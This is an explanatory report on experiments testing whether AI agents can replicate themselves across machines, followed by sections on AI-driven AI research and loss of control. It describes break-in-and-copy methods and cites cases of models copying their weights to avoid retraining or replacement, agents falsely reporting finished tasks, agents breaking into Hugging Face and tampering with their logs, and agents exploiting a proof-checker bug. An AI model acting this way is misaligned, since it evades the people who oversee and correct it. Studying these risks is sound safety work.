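The models that can spread most easily today are far from that description. A small model on a hijacked TV box can be very hard to recall, but the box's hardware limits what it can do, and escaped copies of any size would fall behind the newer models at the leading laboratories. A model that could do the work of a skilled professional would be much more dangerous, but it would probably need data-center hardware, where each copy is expensive to run and the owner of the hardware can turn it off.

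## What replication tests measure and what they have found

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of a model on another machine. The tests differ mainly in how much the agent has to do by itself. In the easiest ones, it already controls the machine that will hold the copy. In harder ones, it has to break in first, and sometimes the copy then has to break into the next machine. Agents became much better at this in 2025 and 2026, but no test has covered everything an agent would need to spread across the open internet.

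### Copying with access already granted

The researchers who coined the term ARA in 2023 also ran the first tests of it. They built four simple agents from the models of the time and gave them 12 tasks related to replication. The agents completed only the easiest. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for what it called self-proliferation. It split the tasks into milestones so that agents could earn partial credit, and found no strong dangerous abilities.

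Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai were the first to report successful self-replication. According to Freiberger's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*, two open-weight models copied themselves in the team's tests, Meta's Llama3.1-70B in 50 percent of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in 90 percent. In a second study in 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 AI systems replicated themselves. Air and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, succeeded 70 percent of the time.

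Critics replied that the task was easy. The agent had its own weights at hand and full access to the copy's destination. It only had to complete about 30 steps of ordinary command-line work, such as finding the files, copying them, starting the program and checking that it responded, and language models were already good at this. The first study also included few trials. The Fudan results are good evidence that open models could copy themselves on hardware they already controlled, but the tests didn't measure whether an agent could get hold of such hardware.

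### Testing the parts separately

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, covers a much wider range of abilities. The institute adapted a method called fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out how a machine could fail. They start with the accident, list what would have to go wrong for it to happen, and break each item down further. The institute started with a model replicating across the internet and arrived at four domains:

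- Obtaining weights: for example, the agent tries to copy a model's weights to another server despite encryption or other security measures.
- Obtaining resources: the agent opens an account with a cloud company, or tries to pass a bank's identity check with a made-up selfie and a matching fake ID.
- Replicating onto compute: the agent sets up a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy then has to do the same.
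- Persistence: the agent builds a system for controlling a network of machines remotely, so that it can keep its access to them.

The four domains contain 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families (the institute's announcement also gives the number of tasks as 65). All tasks run in a sealed-off environment, with simulated versions of outside services, such as payment companies, where possible.

The main results use a score called pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and the attempts don't affect one another, then

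pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The institute reported how many task families a model could do with a pass@10 above 50 percent. For a single task, that requires succeeding on about 6.7 percent of attempts, or one in 15. This standard is reasonable for a step that an agent can repeat until it works, such as renting a server, but too low for a step where one failure would expose the agent, such as getting weights past a developer's security team.

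The institute tested seven leading models. The best one, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when only the hardest versions counted. Models did well where they had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, rent machines of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check. They also struggled to steal weights protected by more realistic defenses and to set up agents that kept running reliably.

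The scores may understate what the models were able to do, because some of the failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability. In some runs, a model reported that it had finished a task when it had done nothing. In others, it identified the environment as simulated and then refused to continue, or it skipped a part of the task that looked unethical.

RepliBench is a component test, so it measures each ability separately. An end-to-end test would require the agent to go through the whole sequence in one run. The institute reasons that a model which can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own. It doesn't claim the reverse, and for several reasons even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

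One reason is that the chance of failure grows with each added stage. An agent that completes each of four stages 60 percent of the time will get through all four in only about 13 percent of attempts (0.6⁴), unless it can go back and repeat a stage. Each component task also starts from a clean setup, while a real replicator would have to deal with the consequences of its earlier mistakes. If it rented a server with a suspicious payment, the hosting company might close the account a week later. A simulated bank is also simpler than a real one and has nobody looking for fraud.

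A low score is not fully reassuring either, because a model may not need all four abilities to replicate. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its own weights, and an agent that runs on hijacked machines doesn't need a bank account or a fake ID. The institute's conclusion holds for the path to replication it had in mind, but the experiments of 2026 mostly tested a different one.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives later results, covering models released up to October 2025. On 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5 percent, while two models from summer 2025 exceeded 60 percent. These figures use a different measure and fewer tasks, so they can't be compared with the earlier 15 out of 20. The models were still better at the early stages, getting money and computing power, than at installing themselves and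 keeping their access. The institute judged them unlikely to succeed under real conditions. As of early December 2026, these appear to be the institute's most recent published RepliBench scores.

### Testing the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, most of them at the research organization Palisade, published the first end-to-end test that included a break-in. They gave an agent a single written instruction to break into a particular server, find the login details, and install a complete copy of a model and its scaffold there. The server ran a website with a security flaw that the researchers had planted. The agent had to find the flaw, decide how to use it, transfer the files and start the model without further help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

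The open-weight models copied themselves, while the closed models, which had no access to their own weights, installed the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model running the agent | Model copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
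| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The best-known number from this study, 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, is the rate at which that model installed a different model rather than a copy of itself. The highest rate of self-replication was 33 percent, for Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-center chip.

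Most of the rates are based on a few dozen runs. By Air and colleagues' method for calculating margins of error, the 81 percent rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 90 percent, and GPT-5.4's 33 percent anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. These ranges are narrow enough to show that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4, but not that GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B are equally good.

Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who thought the trend was the new part of the result. The share of Claude's runs that produced a working copy rose from 6 percent with Opus 4 to 81 percent with Opus 4.6, nine months later. The researchers recorded each step, which shows where the improvement came from. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it copied the weights in only eight, started the model in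 four, and got answers from it in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and got a working copy in 29. So the improvement was in installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine. The test couldn't have detected much progress at breaking in, because that step was already too easy for Opus 4.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make more copies. They saved the state of a server after a successful run and used it as the starting point for an attack on a new target with a different flaw. Again excluding refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of runs in the first round, 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. At these rates, a chain of three copies would succeed about once in 930 attempts if each copy had only one try. But a copy could try again, since a failed attempt had no consequences in this test.

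In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, from there to Finland and from there to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction, but the researchers had prepared each machine so that the target's usual name led to the next machine. This shows that such a chain is possible outside a single laboratory, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

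The servers were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw, no firewall for its website, and no software to detect intruders. The website also stored the login details for the whole server, which real websites rarely do, so a real attacker would usually need several more steps. But Air and colleagues used ordinary scaffolds and didn't train any of the models for the task. Better scaffolds or training could have raised the success rates.

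Guan and colleagues, who built the adaptive worm at the University of Toronto, gave their agent less help. It had no list of targets and no information about the network, so it had to find the machines and their weaknesses itself. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on a test network of 33 machines. On average, it correctly identified the weakness of 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 and put a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

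Unlike in the Palisade tests, most of the worm's failures were failed break-ins. Once it controlled a machine, it nearly always copied itself. One reason is that copies on weaker machines relied on a model running elsewhere, so copying took less work. In the main runs, the captured machines had no real graphics chips. Guan and colleagues tested the full installation of the model separately, and it succeeded in 69 percent of 32 attempts.

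Their experiment also suggests that component tests can underestimate small models. Earlier researchers, including the RepliBench team, had concluded that models of this size were too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues used an unmodified model from 2025 but built an elaborate scaffold around it. The scaffold divided each attack into phases, recorded what the agent had found, stopped it from repeating failed attempts, and looked up relevant technical information. Guan and colleagues think that the small models in earlier tests could reason well enough and mainly lacked knowledge. If so, the result of testing a small model in a simple scaffold depends as much on the scaffold as on the model. But part of the worm's ability then comes from the scaffold's designers, and a model that escaped by itself would have to do without their help or build something similar.

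Several times, the agent also changed its own program after an attack or a copy had failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore kept all the barriers containing it outside the machines it could control.

### Small models on cheap devices

All these tests used computers powerful enough to run the models. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic wanted to know whether replication could work on household devices, and they divided the question into several experiments, published on October 12, 2026.

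Researchers first looked at whether everyday devices can run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across them, because no single box had enough memory for the whole model. The researchers set this up themselves, so it tested the hardware and not an agent.

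It worked, but at only 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or a piece of one), according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. At that speed, a 500-token answer takes more than 21 minutes. The article says the researchers also calculated what an attacker could do with two million such devices, about the size of a real network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf. The devices could run 133,000 copies of the model, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100 chips. Hyperstack used 32 of these chips to run a single installation of Kimi K3.

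Another experiment tested whether a small model, with 9 billion parameters, could install another model on unfamiliar hardware. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got Llama 3.1 8B running on eight of nine types of hardware, including ordinary computers and small circuit boards. Installation is often the hardest part for a conventional program, because each type of device needs different software and fails in different ways.

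When an agent got stuck, the researchers started a new one and gave it its predecessors' notes, including what they had tried and which errors they had encountered. Nolan reports that this raised the success rate from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. The weights stayed the same throughout. Letting the small model consult the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, according to 华尔街见闻, because the small model couldn't come up with the right questions.

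Inherited notes are a simple form of adaptation, but a replicator could also change its weights from one generation to the next. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested this with several methods, including copying the weights with random changes and having a parent model teach its offspring. Small models can in principle evolve this way, and they become better adapted to narrow niches. But selection also favors fewer random changes, and a language model, unlike an animal, can eliminate them entirely, which may limit how far it evolves. Hintze considers replication by teaching technically and economically infeasible for large models for now.

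The experiment that attracted the most attention tested the steps together. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices and placed a worm on one. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Only one of the open-weight models they tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. With that model, the worm reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

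The result has two large limitations. The researchers had removed the login from the devices, so the worm could connect without a password. And although GLM-5.2 did the difficult work, it installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller and weaker model, rather than a copy of itself. There is no evidence that Llama could have continued the spread alone.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, made a similar criticism in a post that Nolan quotes. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the devices had no access protection. In his view, the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still didn't support its headline claim. The objection about the instructions is weaker than the other two, because a criminal would give the same instructions. The missing passwords matter more, although many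 cheap home devices are poorly protected.

Zhou and Freeman extrapolated from the past progress of small models and estimated that models with up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and that small replicators could follow soon afterward. As of early December, no published test appears to have confirmed or refuted this. Qwen3.6-27B, a model of that size, has already replicated on better hardware in the Palisade tests. It remains unclear whether a small model can do the same on a cheap device, where it runs slowly and has little spare memory.

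### Ability and inclination

In all the experiments described so far, the agent replicated because someone had told it to, so the experiments measure whether a model can replicate, not whether it would without an instruction. The second question matters mainly for models that might escape on their own. A criminal who releases a self-copying agent supplies the instruction, so that danger exists even if the model would never replicate unprompted.

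A test of inclination gives the agent a task other than replication and a chance to copy itself while doing it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents access to a cluster, a group of computers on which they could start and stop programs. The paper reports that more than half of the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. This result needs careful interpretation because it depends on what counts as replication in such a setting.

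*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Shanghai AI Laboratory report on risk tests, describes two scenarios of this kind. In one, the agent has to keep an AI service running smoothly as the number of requests rises and falls. Starting more copies of the model is a normal part of this job, but it becomes a problem when the agent starts far more than it needs or ignores a limit on how many it may run. In the other, an automatic process keeps shutting down some of the services to save resources, and the researchers observe whether the agent responds by replicating.

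An agent can fail either test without any wish to survive. It may only be trying to keep the service available, and treat a shutdown as a technical fault to work around. The outcome could still be dangerous, because people who want to remove the copies would face the same resistance. But the remedy would differ, because clear limits and permissions might be enough for an overeager agent but would not be enough for one trying to escape.

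Other experiments give the model a reason to escape. Air and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the opportunity, the model tried to take its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. In another 2024 study, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. The researchers constructed the conflict in both studies, so the results show what can trigger an escape attempt but don't measure how often one would occur in normal use.

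The AI Security Institute has interpreted the evidence slightly differently over time. When it introduced RepliBench, it suggested that a lack of ability, rather than of motivation, might be the main thing keeping models from escaping. Its trends report added that models had still made no spontaneous attempts, even though their scores had risen considerably. The absence of attempts meant little when models would have failed anyway, and it means more now that they can succeed at some of the steps. But the evidence is weakened by models' ability to recognize tests.

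Refusals also provide some evidence of a model's inclination, though less than one might expect. GPT-5.4 refused 56 percent of the time in the Palisade tests, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33 to 15 percent. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62 percent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 percent in the third round. These large swings suggest that refusal is more a reaction to the wording and the situation than a stable trait. Presenting the task as a security contest or a safety test could get a model to attempt a task it would otherwise refuse.

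### What the tests leave out

No single test has combined all the stages. RepliBench includes earning money and keeping access, but as separate tasks in a simulation. The end-to-end experiments of 2026 connect the other stages, but their agents did not have to pay for hardware or survive for weeks while people tried to remove them. As a result, surplus earnings and removal rates remain almost entirely unmeasured, though the growth of a population of copies depends on them.

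The tests also don't measure how well an agent can find suitable machines, which is probably the main bottleneck on the real internet. Air and colleagues gave their agent the address of each target, and every machine in the Toronto network had a weakness. An agent with a success rate of 81 percent per suitable target would still spread slowly if it rarely found one. But it could search continuously, so the rarity of targets might not stop it.

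The test networks also had no active defense. They had no defensive AI agents and no security staff who might notice a sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes, the size of the Qwen3.5-122B weights, and disconnect the machine. A replicator might behave differently if it were being pursued, for example by copying itself more slowly to avoid attention, but none of the experiments gave it a reason to.

A more realistic test would fill some of these gaps but also be more dangerous. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real people and systems outside their task. The institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind and resumed most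 of its work around the beginning of October 2026, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run.

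## How AI that improves AI could outrun human control

The argument for the redesign route goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). Good wrote that once people had a capable enough machine, they could use it to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

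Good published his better-known version six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and machines like it would design all the later ones. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the machines may run short of something else research needs.

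### The argument today

The modern version of the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do it better, or do more of it at the same cost.
3. These gains outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. People can then no longer check or steer the result.

The first three premises lead only to fast progress. A company could make fast progress and still understand its models, test them properly and stop when a test failed. It could also lose control of its AI systems while progress continued at the usual pace, by handing its research over to them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the automation of research and the acceleration of progress as dangers that can arise separately.

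AI systems already do part of AI research, including most of the coding at leading AI companies, though they sometimes cheat or misreport what they have done. According to the modern argument, AI systems with only the ability of ordinary human researchers could speed up progress if they were fast and numerous enough. Good's version required a machine better than every human.

Most of the debate is about software, meaning better training methods, data and code for the chips a company already has. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software improvements could make progress faster and faster even if the number of chips stayed the same.

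### The growth model

Economists have a standard formula for how research effort turns into better technology. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how much a company can get out of a given set of chips, and E is research effort. The left side is how fast A improves.

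The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 41 percent, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 29 percent every time A doubles.

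Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The formula then simplifies to

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r is greater than 1.

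With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer. The table shows how these small differences add up over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use as an estimate of the recent pace.

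| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 63 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 34 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 18 months |

Progress accelerates if r exceeds 1, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1.2 and β were 1, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 13 percent less time than the one before, instead of 7 percent less.

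The formula also has the absurd consequence that infinitely many doublings fit into about five and a half years if each takes 7 percent less time than the last. Chan and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model breaks down at extreme speeds. Some problems have to be solved in order, chips can run only so fast, and r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The useful question is how much progress would happen before then.

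### Estimates of r

The values in the last row of the table come from historical data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Ho and Whitfill, estimated r in three areas of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and λ and β average 1.40 and 1.01. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

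The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The 90 percent intervals for the three areas run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71, and from 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

These intervals don't cover every source of error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which is a crude measure of work. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains that look like better ideas may have come from more computing. In that case, r would be lower on a fixed set of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements from post-training and better scaffolds, which could make r higher. Economists have also tested the formula on industries that grow by a few percent a year, much slower than the growth considered here.

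Cunningham and colleagues use a simpler method to estimate that r is about 1. If progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimate that efficiency and inputs, including computing for experiments, have both tripled each year, which would put AI research exactly on the boundary. But the estimates of software progress they cite range from threefold to tenfold a year, with the highest coming from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). If efficiency had grown tenfold a year and inputs had only tripled, r would be about 2.

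All of this assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do some of it, doubling A doesn't double research effort, so r alone can't determine whether the acceleration sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues add a measure of how much each improvement in AI helps the researchers. They calculate that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself.

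Cunningham and colleagues then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, as an internal survey suggested, productivity rose about 9 percent per point (1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4). They think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true gain would be even smaller. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

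### Whether computing power is the limit

AI research requires experiments as well as thinking, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10 percent. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

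How much this matters depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. If thinking and computing start with equal weight, research speed compared with today's is

speed = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is the amount of thinking and K the amount of computing, both set to 1 today. A negative ρ (rho) means that research needs some of each. Suppose K stays at 1 and L becomes infinite. The term with L disappears, and the speed can't rise above 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this limit is 2⁵, or 32. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives about 30 for the same ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

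A limit like that wouldn't be very reassuring, since a thirtyfold speed-up would fit a year of progress into about 12 days. But the limit is extremely sensitive to ρ, going from only fourfold at −0.5 to about a thousandfold at −0.1. Epoch AI, which raised this objection, acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

History gives some reason to think the limit is high. The amount of computing per researcher has changed enormously over the years, and neither people nor chips have become an absolute barrier. This argument is weaker if researchers need to experiment on models nearly as large as the best ones. Those experiments have required more computing as the best models have grown, so a company with more chips in total can't necessarily run many more of them.

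The dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software wouldn't help by itself. Each experiment would take less computing power, but the company could also train a more powerful model with the same chips, and the experiments would have to grow to match that model.

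Researchers can already predict some properties of a large model from much smaller ones, and better methods might let them predict more. More capable AI might also choose its experiments better and need fewer of them. Forethought points out that improved algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient. But some improvements show their full value only in large models. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gave large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A researcher who tested it only on small models could have underestimated it.

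Training time is a separate limit, because the largest runs can take three months or more and a faster researcher can't make the chips finish sooner. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both this and the cost of experiments. For example, a company can keep improving the same model through post-training, though nobody knows how far that can go before the company has to train a new one.

Forethought's researchers still expect a large but limited acceleration. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden give about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Both estimates assume AI has already taken over AI research, so they are not the chances that an explosion will happen.

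Ho and Whitfill argue that both sides rely on weaker data than most people realize, and that experiments would help most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and comparing their progress. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both. Only AI companies can properly run either the experiment or the survey.

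### Losses, delays and dead ends

A better AI system speeds up research only if its work makes it into the next one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a number that resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, *a* is how much a more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training, and σ (sigma) is how fast further progress gets harder. An improvement leads to larger improvements in later rounds if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

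Suppose a is 3 and σ is 2. If 60 percent of the gain survives, R is 0.9, and if 80 percent survives, R is 1.2. So a company could start a self-amplifying loop by getting better at using the model's ideas, even without a smarter model. People can stay involved in such a loop if they work quickly enough.

Delay limits how fast the loop can run, because an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is 44 percent growth a year. In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change R. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look ordinary.

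The loop can also involve several companies. If an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other, the combined figure is 1.1, even though neither company reaches 1 alone. Assessing each company separately would miss the gains each gets from the other's work.

Burtsev's model also shows why amplification can end. As researchers use up the opportunities in one approach, σ rises until R falls below 1 again, though a major new idea can restart the process. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI may be good at improving only part of the system. If a training run uses equal computing power for two processes and AI makes one a hundred times as efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient.

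*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives other reasons why the loop might stall. AI researchers would still have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish, and the resources needed to keep the loop going might grow too fast. Today's models may also depend on concepts that people have already worked out. For example, a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity.

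Genewein and colleagues are less worried that research will get harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could increase its number of automated researchers 20-fold within hours by taking chips away from other work.

They consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers. A loop in which AI improves AI needs an evaluator, and a rapidly improving system soon outgrows the existing tests. Progress may then stall. It may also continue in the wrong direction, because a weak test can let the system score well without doing what the test was meant to measure, and those scores would hide the problem.

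### From fast progress to loss of control

Faster progress leaves less time to test each model. Suppose a company builds a new generation every six months and spends two months testing it. If progress becomes ten times as fast but testing still takes two months, a new generation arrives every 18 days, and the company has built three more by the time it gets the first results. It could wait for the results, but it would lose most of the added speed, and a competitor might not wait.

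Clymer and colleagues call this adaptation lag, and it affects governments too. When they wrote in 2025, the American and British testing institutes examined models only before a public release, so a company could have developed several generations of models internally before either institute saw one.

There might also be little warning. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the standard growth model can't be used to predict how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. With r at 1.2, the first four doublings would take 4.5, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.7 months. Published estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, which correspond to doubling times of 7.6 and 3.6 months. These estimates differ by much more than the doubling time would shorten, so an outsider could easily mistake the start of an explosion for an error in the data.

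Speed also puts pressure on companies to remove human review. If review takes up 10 percent of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, review then takes up more than half of the remaining time. Dropping it would roughly double the speed again. A manager could see that benefit at once but might not notice the added risk until something went wrong.

People who stop doing the research also lose practice at it. Chan and colleagues warn that human researchers could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. A company might then rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, which could work if the checkers improved as fast as the systems they checked. AI might also speed up safety research. But nobody yet knows how to make AI oversight reliable, and Chan and colleagues say recent models have become harder to oversee.

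In 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Staff would use the same kind of records to check automated research.

In the other case, which Genewein and colleagues describe, agents were trying to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. They had no way to stop the cheating, but the researchers who ran the study think these agents could have contained it if they had been able to call in a person or penalize the cheats.

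An AI system that helps to build its successor can pass on its faults. It may write the training examples, grade the new model's answers and write the code that tests it. If the older model wrongly grades confident answers as accurate, the new model may learn to favor them too. When that model grades the next one, the error compounds. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the older model having any aims of its own.

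Clymer and colleagues describe how a model with hidden aims might deliberately undermine the safety of models it helps develop. It might plant dangerous knowledge or goals in training data, falsify the results of safety experiments, or fail to report bad behavior in the models it grades. The model would need to have such aims, recognize a useful opportunity and avoid detection. Clymer and colleagues present this sabotage as a possibility, and it is more speculative than the risk of ordinary errors passing from one model to the next.

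Both dangers grow with the number of generations. Suppose each new generation has one serious fault and reviewers catch it 95 percent of the time. With two generations a year, the chance that at least one fault gets through is about 10 percent. With twenty generations a year, it is 64 percent, even if the reviewers stay as good. They could still find the fault later and go back to an earlier model, as long as they kept a copy and knew when the fault first appeared. Finding the fault would be much harder if they were using the faulty models to look for it.

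## What AI research tests measure and what they have found

The argument for the redesign route depends on how much AI systems speed up AI research, which can be studied in three ways. Benchmarks score an agent's work on a research task. Productivity trials compare people's work with and without AI. Measures of a laboratory's overall progress track whether its models are improving faster than before. Benchmarks are the easiest to repeat but the least representative of work inside a company. Overall progress matters most for loss of control, but it is the hardest to attribute to AI.

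### The first benchmarks

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on the same work. Its seven tasks include speeding up a program that runs on graphics chips and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger training run. With a total of two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents tried standard ideas very quickly, but extra time helped them much less than it helped people.

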